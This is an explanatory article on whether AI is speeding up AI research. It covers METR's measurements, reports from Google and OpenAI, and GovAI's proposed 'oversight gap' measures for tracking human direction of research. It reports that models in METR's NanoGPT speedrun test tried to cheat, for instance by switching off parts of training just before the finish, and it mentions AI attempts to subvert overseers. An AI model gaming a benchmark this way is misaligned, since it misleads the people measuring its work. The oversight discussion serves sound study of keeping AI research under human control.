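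AI is credited in the records with finding 15 of the 36 flaws in cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's. Either Microsoft's records leave out much of AI's help, or people were looking harder for flaws. Many of the new finds were also minor, including 12 of the 15 credited to AI in cURL, which had the lowest severity rating. Across all software, the number of flaws disclosed rose 45% in the first half of the year, while the number that attackers were known to exploit rose 10%.

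Mathematics probably sped up too, but its progress is harder to measure. Combinatorics papers submitted to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, though more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. In 2026, AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists, including the Jacobian conjecture, which Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge disproved in three or more dimensions. The number of recorded solutions to the hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős also rose, but it had already risen in 2024 for reasons METR could not explain.

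Some of this mathematics needed little direction. METR quotes Anthropic's account of its work on the Riemann hypothesis, in which an employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model. METR cautions that a simple prompt can hide the expertise that goes into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer. In this case, choosing the problem took no research taste, because the Riemann hypothesis was already famous.

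METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the category closest to AI research. It tracked seven long-running efforts, including a chess engine, file compression, industrial planning software and the speed of training small AI models. The chess engine, Stockfish, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and a language model had contributed one small patch. An AI system set a speed record for training an image classifier, cutting the time by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.

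METR also tested unsupervised optimisation directly on one of the seven, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% improvement. It let models work alone on an already well-tuned version, spending up to $10,000 a run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1% and 1.5% faster. The older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when METR checked them. The contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the ideas usable, though many were only adjustments to settings. The models also tried to cheat, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

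METR defines the "expenditure horizon" as the spending level at which a person and an AI deliver equal gains. The best model's was about $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the whole contest. METR did not include newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, so the result is a poor guide to the end of 2026. It also covers only AI working alone. People using AI well might do better than either people or AI alone, so a tiny gain from AI alone is compatible with a large speedup at a company where researchers and Claude work together.

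Secrecy may partly explain the flat public record. A company that finds a faster way to train has good reason to keep it secret, whereas a security flaw usually becomes public once someone has fixed it. Anthropic has also limited how much the public version of Fable 5 will help with pretraining pipelines and other work on leading models, so outsiders can't get the same help as Anthropic's staff. This explains the speedruns better than it explains chess engines or compression. METR also suggests that people may have spent far more on searching for security flaws, or that AI may be better suited to finding them.

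### What Google and OpenAI report

Google's October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at the company. Some parts of the research were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Decrypt's October article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

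The 88% is compatible with Anthropic's figure of more than 80% of merged code written by Claude, because Anthropic counted who wrote the code and Google counted whether a person helped shape it. A change can count toward both if an engineer tells the model what to build and the model builds it. Google's figure is more useful for judging autonomy. It leaves about 12% of changes that AI made without steering, but doesn't measure how important those changes were.

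On 29 November The News International published *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He used the term in the same broad sense as Amodei. AI could be a major factor in the gains without speeding them up, if it only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Models could also be released more often with a smaller improvement in each. Research may have sped up after October, but the interview is weak evidence of that because it gave no measurement comparable to the index.

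OpenAI describes more acceleration than Google does, but people play the same role at both companies. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI believes agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but expects overall progress to increase less than the amount of code and the number of experiments. People still set priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

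OpenAI's November figures show that the intern's work is uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without help, agents completed 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agent work a day. The 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on OpenAI's real work, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

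The gap is wider if the work has to be reliable. Naam's comparisons imply that at an 80% success rate, the horizon was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of the difference may come from the tasks. METR makes sure its tasks are clear and self-contained, while real requests can be vague, badly conceived or impossible, and even a better model could not complete an impossible one. The lower figures are still the relevant ones for deciding how much to supervise an agent, because they reflect the requests people actually make.

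Other data from OpenAI point toward faster progress. The company published how well 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 predict text from its own codebase after pretraining alone, measured by log-perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February, about seven times as fast. A late start on reinforcement learning, which nostalgebraist proposed as the cause of Anthropic's speedup, would not readily explain this change, because the scores come from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

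But the change is almost too large for better research to explain either. Over a modest range, each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers this kind of score by roughly the same amount. If OpenAI's effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, a slope seven times as steep would mean it now grows ten-million-fold a year. OpenAI probably changed something else too. It may have moved from small models to much larger ones, or used training data that looked more like its own code. Figures on model size and training data would show how much of the improvement could be due to faster research.

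### How to tell whether people are losing direction

In March, Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research group GovAI, proposed measures for tracking how far AI has automated AI research. Some assess what AI can do, for example through tests on research tasks and randomised comparisons of people working with and without it. Others are staff surveys and records of headcount, spending and computing power. The rest concern oversight, which the paper defines as understanding the research well enough to exercise informed control over it.

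The paper's central idea is an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The gap can grow even when a company reviews more work. If 100 experiments a month need careful review and people review 90, the gap is 10. If AI raises the number to 300 and people review 180, they have doubled their reviewing, but the gap has grown to 120. AI can also narrow the gap by doing researchers' routine work or by checking other AI systems, provided the company spends the time it saves on oversight.

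Several of the proposed measures could reveal that people were directing less of the research, though most have an innocent explanation too.

| Measure | Possible sign of weaker human direction | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | AI decides which large training runs go ahead | people ask for advice but still decide |
| How researchers spend their time | less time choosing and designing experiments | AI has made designing them quicker |
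| Lists of what AI is permitted to do | agents need approval for fewer actions | better safeguards make approval unnecessary |
| Reviews of how well oversight worked | more serious errors get past people | investigators search more thoroughly |
| Capital's share of research spending | spending shifts from staff to machines | chips become more expensive |

The first measure is the most direct, because it would show who makes the choices that METR found still needed people. Chan and colleagues consider it one of the more feasible for companies to start with. They would be especially worried if AI's part in such decisions grew while defects in its work were also rising. Headcount and spending are easier to collect but less informative, since a laboratory could keep hiring researchers whose main job was to approve what AI proposed.

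Two of these measures resemble figures that companies have begun to publish. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post, in November, shows how its researchers divide their time and how its spending on agents compares with its staff costs. For the most sensitive measures, including high-stakes decisions and attempts by AI to subvert its overseers, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. That would avoid some of the redactions that limited METR's report, but the public still wouldn't learn which companies had let the role of their staff shrink.
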